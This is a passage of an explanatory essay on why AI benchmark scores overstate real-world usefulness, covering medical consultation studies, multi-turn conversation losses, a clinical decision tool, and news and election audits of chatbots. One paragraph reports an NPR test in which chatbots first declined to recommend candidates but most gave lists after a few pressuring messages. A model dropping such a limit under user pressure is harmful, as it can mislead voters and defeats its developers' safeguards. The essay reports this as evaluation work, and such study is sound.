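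The drop from 95% to under 35% probably exaggerates the loss, because the scoring favours long lists. A model that listed ten possible conditions would have had far more chances of a match than a participant who named one or two. Comparing courses of action is fairer because only one choice was allowed. On that measure the models averaged 56.3% alone, at least 12 percentage points more than people using them, although the difference for Llama 3 was not statistically significant. The comparison with the control group also avoids this problem, because people in both groups followed the same instructions.

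### Whether benchmarks or simulated patients predicted the result

Bean and colleagues then checked whether a benchmark would have revealed the problem. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which is based on medical licensing exams, and compared the models' scores with participants' results on the matching scenarios. The two were largely uncorrelated. The models usually scored at least 60%, the pass mark for human candidates, but in several cases a model scored over 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded.

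The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because the comparison covers only ten scenarios and three models, and some topics had very few questions. Tinnitus had six, so the score of a model with a true accuracy of 80% on that topic would have a standard error of about 16 points. The comparison shows that a benchmark score on a topic is a poor guide to how well users will handle that topic, but it can't show whether models with higher average scores generally help people more. Testing that would require many more models.

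The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated patients. GPT-4o played a patient with no medical knowledge, read a scenario and consulted one of the three models about it. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time. Their choices were also far more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patient chose the right action either in all ten trials or in none.

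The simulation only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients were 10 points better at choosing an action in one scenario than in another, real GPT-4o users were only about 3 points better. For naming conditions, the simulated and real results were unrelated. This matters beyond medicine because developers often test conversations with simulated users, who are much cheaper than real ones.

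### Newer models and trained users

All three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. Llama 3 already named a relevant condition 99.2% of the time when it had the whole scenario, so more medical knowledge could hardly have helped it there. More knowledge could have helped with the course of action, which the models got right only a little over half the time when tested without users. A newer model might also ask better questions or explain more clearly which suggestion is most likely. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much current chatbots help users, but it does show that a score close to 100% isn't enough to conclude that they help.

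The artificial setting is another limitation. Participants worked from a written description and may have been less motivated than someone with a real headache. A real patient can also check whether a symptom is getting worse. But a frightened patient may describe symptoms less clearly than someone reading them from a screen.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a benchmark's tidy case and a patient's first message. To test newer models, the researchers had physicians write four conversations that open with incomplete, misspelled and harmless-sounding messages, then gradually reveal a danger. The researchers check whether the model asks the key questions first, corrects an unsafe plan, judges urgency sensibly despite missing facts and leaves a useful summary for a clinician. Four conversations are too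 few to estimate an error rate.

People with medical training may benefit more from using a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those who used a model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who didn't. The difference was largest for a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, which 85.3% of the students with a model identified, compared with none of the others.

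That trial was small, and rare diseases give a model more room to help than the common conditions in the Oxford scenarios, which many people could recognise without help. Medical training doesn't guarantee that people will use a model well either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a language model did only marginally better at diagnosis than physicians without one, and both did worse than the model alone.

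### Questions revealed over several turns

A model can also fail to use information that it needs, even when the user eventually supplies all of it. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), using 15 models and six kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and summarising. They split complete benchmark questions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message.

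One of the questions is about Jay, who can make 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Given all the facts, the answer is 60/(20 − 8) = 5 hours. In the split version, the user mentions the melting last. A model that has already answered 3 hours should then discard that answer, but the models often relied on their earlier attempts.

Average performance fell from 90% when the user gave the full question at once to 65% when the user revealed it gradually. Performance dropped even in conversations with only two user messages. Laban and colleagues attributed the drop to a small loss of aptitude (performance in the best conversations) and a large increase in unreliability (the gap between the best and worst conversations). Stronger models tended to be more reliable when they received complete questions, but all the models were very unreliable in conversations.

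According to *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), when a question arrived in pieces over several messages, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only about 60% of the performance they had when the same pieces arrived in a single message. Researchers suggest this happened because the models wrote long replies, proposed solutions too early, and relied on wrong assumptions they had made about missing details. The rewording of the questions doesn't seem to be the main cause.

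The size of the loss with real users is less clear. Laban and colleagues think they have underestimated it, because their simulated user always eventually supplies everything needed. But the simulation could also make the loss look larger, because its user gives at most one new fact per message, while a real person might answer three questions at once. They treat the simulation as a way to study how models behave, not people. That seems wise, since simulated patients predicted real ones poorly.

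Later models still have this weakness, though it seems to be shrinking. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 627 questions and five models.

| Model | Points lost when the user reveals the question gradually |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

Grok 4.5 had the highest score on complete questions, but GPT-5.6 Luna lost fewer points in conversation. This supports Li and colleagues' conclusion that a better score on complete questions doesn't necessarily mean a model copes better with conversation. But the results also offer some support for average scores, because Grok lost fewer points than the three older or smaller models. With only five models, it is hard to say how close the relationship is.

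The researchers tested whether a model's own earlier replies were misleading it by replacing each of them with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final answer again. Scores rose by 2.7 points on average (interval 1.3 to 4.1), but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 22.3 points on tasks that involve calling software functions and fell by 13.3 points on programming, where earlier drafts are presumably useful. Among tasks that a model either passes or fails, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into passes and 195 of 1,329 passes into failures.

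Some of those conversations may have succeeded by luck, since a model sometimes succeeds when it tries again. But in a smaller check on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, replacing the earlier replies worked much better than rerunning the final answer with the history unchanged. An early wrong answer can therefore harm later answers, and a user who notices one might do better to start a new conversation with all the facts in the first message.

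### A tool that helped clinicians

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, avoided several of these problems by building a model into its clinicians' work. Its older software used decision trees to give reminders about some common conditions, but didn't handle the variety of cases well. An early assistant based on a language model helped somewhat. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda then wanted a tool that would intervene at key decisions without wearing clinicians out with alerts.

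AI Consult, a new tool, reviews a clinician's records and decisions during a visit and flags possible mistakes, but the clinician decides what to do. OpenAI and Penda studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, comparing clinicians who had the tool with those who didn't. Independent physicians checked the records for errors. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

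These are relative reductions. If clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in 30% of visits, a 16% reduction would lower that to about 25%. That would still be a substantial benefit in a busy clinic, and the evidence comes from real patients instead of invented scenarios.

The result needs some caution because the companies that made the tool helped run the study. The physicians also judged visits from written records, so the tool could make care look better than it is by prompting clinicians to write fuller notes. Fewer errors in the records also don't prove that patients recovered sooner.

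Still, the contrast with the Oxford study makes sense. A member of the public has to know which symptoms to report and then judge the reply without help. AI Consult works from notes written by someone trained to examine patients, who can also recognise a bad suggestion. A model's average benchmark score would be the same in both settings.

### News and election audits

Audits of live chatbots measure the whole product, which includes web search, hidden instructions and safety filters as well as the model. The largest news audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity news questions in 14 languages and assessed over 3,000 answers.

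The EBU and BBC reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Problems with sources were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included attributing a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. Serious accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details, affected 20%. A trade publication's headline, *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, is misleading if readers take "error" to mean a false statement, because an accurate answer can still cite the wrong article.

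The differences between the products suggest that many of these faults don't come from a lack of knowledge. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while each of the other assistants was below 25%. That gap probably has more to do with how the products find and cite articles than with what the models know. EBU and BBC also found some progress since an earlier BBC study, and EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

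An audit with no comparison group can also make chatbots look worse than the alternatives. When the American broadcaster NPR tested chatbots on foreign propaganda, they debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) quotes an expert who said that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if three-quarters of a class got the answers right with an ordinary search engine. The remark is a reminder that search engines make mistakes too, though it isn't a measurement of how students would do. The Oxford study is more informative here because it had a control group.

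Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, with mixed results. The questions covered the practicalities of voting, such as registration deadlines. McQue (2026) reported on the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of the answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

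Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. The other four chatbots averaged about 7%, assuming every chatbot answered the same number of questions. According to the nonprofit's report, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question.

Claude's result in the Dewey Square test is surprising, since versions of Claude lead AA-Omniscience on both accuracy and net score. But the Dewey Square test may have used a different version, and AA-Omniscience tests what a model can answer without looking anything up. A voter needs this year's deadline, which a model may have to look up. Better recall won't help much if the product doesn't search or finds an outdated page.

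Anthropic objected that the testers did part of the research through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's answers there against its answers on the web and found them comparable. This weakens the objection, but the comparison was internal, so outsiders can't easily tell how thorough it was. Anthropic also said it had recently changed Claude's default instructions on its website to improve replies to people who ask for voting advice. A company can therefore change what users see without changing the model that a benchmark tests.

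NPR ran a separate test to see whether five chatbots would recommend candidates. All five declined at first. After two or three more messages, in which the tester claimed to be in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to at least some of the invented voters. A benchmark limited to the first reply would have recorded five refusals. OpenAI replied that the experiment was designed to get a particular response and didn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT.

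Usage records support OpenAI's point about how rare such requests are. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% users asked whom or what to vote for. Even if a third of all answers about elections were wrong, they would add less than 0.2 percentage points to Claude's overall error rate, weighted by use. But such an error would matter a great deal to a voter who missed a deadline because of it.

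A larger test found errors in the information that the products retrieved. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post analysis of more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots produced for addresses across the United States. ChatGPT included a Missouri Senate race that wasn't taking place, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. The chatbots often repeated mistakes from websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged access to trusted election data, but this didn't prevent the errors.

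### The "37% gap"

A widely repeated claim of a 37% gap between laboratory tests and real deployment is usually sourced to *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025), a paper about AI agents for businesses. Mehta didn't measure the gap, but attributes it to research at Amazon Web Services, cited as "Liu et al. 2024".

The cited paper, *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration*, is actually by Shu, Das and colleagues (2024). The researchers compared a team of cooperating AI agents with a single agent that had all the same tools. On software tasks, the team succeeded 90% of the time and the single agent 53%, and the 37 is the difference in percentage points. Both results came from simulations in which language models played the users and produced the tools' responses, so the figure does not measure how far performance drops in real deployment.

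In Mehta's own experiment, fifteen people who manage AI projects in businesses rated how ready six agents were for use. Accuracy correlated with their ratings at 0.41, while a score that also covered cost, speed, security and consistency correlated at 0.83. Mehta describes this as predicting "production success", but the ratings were the managers' opinions about readiness, and nobody measured how often the agents succeeded in production.

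### Where the gap comes from

The gap has several causes that need different fixes, so no single percentage could describe it. A tester could separate the causes by asking the same questions in increasingly realistic settings. The figures in the table are invented.

| Setting | Right answers | Likely reason for the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer interface, multiple choice | 88% | |
| Developer interface, free answers | 80% | Format and scoring |
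| Public app, same wording | 74% | Product |
| Public app, members of the public | 60% | Interaction with users |

In this example, the first test overstates what people get from the app by 28 points, and half of that comes from their interaction with it. In the first setting, the model gets 12% wrong because of its own limitations and any mistakes in the answer key. The causes don't always simply add together, since users may correct some of the model's errors or lead it into new ones.

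In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They tested GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B alone, then had people answer the questions with and without help from one of the models. When the models tested alone could reply only with a letter, their accuracy differed from that of people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. When the models could reply freely, the difference was 10 points, so about half of the apparent gap came from the test's format.

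*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that a test's format can also affect how well chatbots score at judging how urgently someone needs care. One such test, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, uses four levels of urgency. One level is seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and the next is going to an emergency department. A chatbot that would normally tell a patient to call a doctor today, and to go to hospital if the pain got worse, has to choose one of the two. If its choice is marked wrong, the reason might be the scale more than the advice.

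Gemini's citation problems and the election errors that chatbots copied from websites seem to come mainly from the product, so developers can fix them by improving search or instructions without changing the model. The losses that Laban and colleagues measured come mostly from the model, because their simulated user supplied every fact that the task required. In the Oxford study, users and models both contributed to the losses, since people left out symptoms and the models didn't always ask for them. It would be unfair to blame only the users, because patients don't know which details matter, which is why doctors interview them.

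Chang and colleagues also provide the clearest evidence that benchmark scores can predict results with users. GPT-4o scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B when the models worked alone, and people who used GPT-4o also did better on average than people who used Llama, so choosing between the two models by test score would have been right. On the mathematics questions, people who used GPT-4o did significantly better than people working without AI, though worse than GPT-4o alone.

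But GPT-4o's lead was much smaller when people used the models. It led by 25 points when the models answered freely on their own, by 9 points when people consulted them straight away, and by 5 points when people tried each question themselves first. Users sometimes recognised the weaker model's mistakes, and they sometimes gave the stronger one less information than the benchmark would have. A model's accuracy alone on a question was also a poor guide to its accuracy with users on that question. The correlation between the two was only about 0.45. If involving a person made no difference, the researchers would have expected it to be between 0.88 and 0.94.
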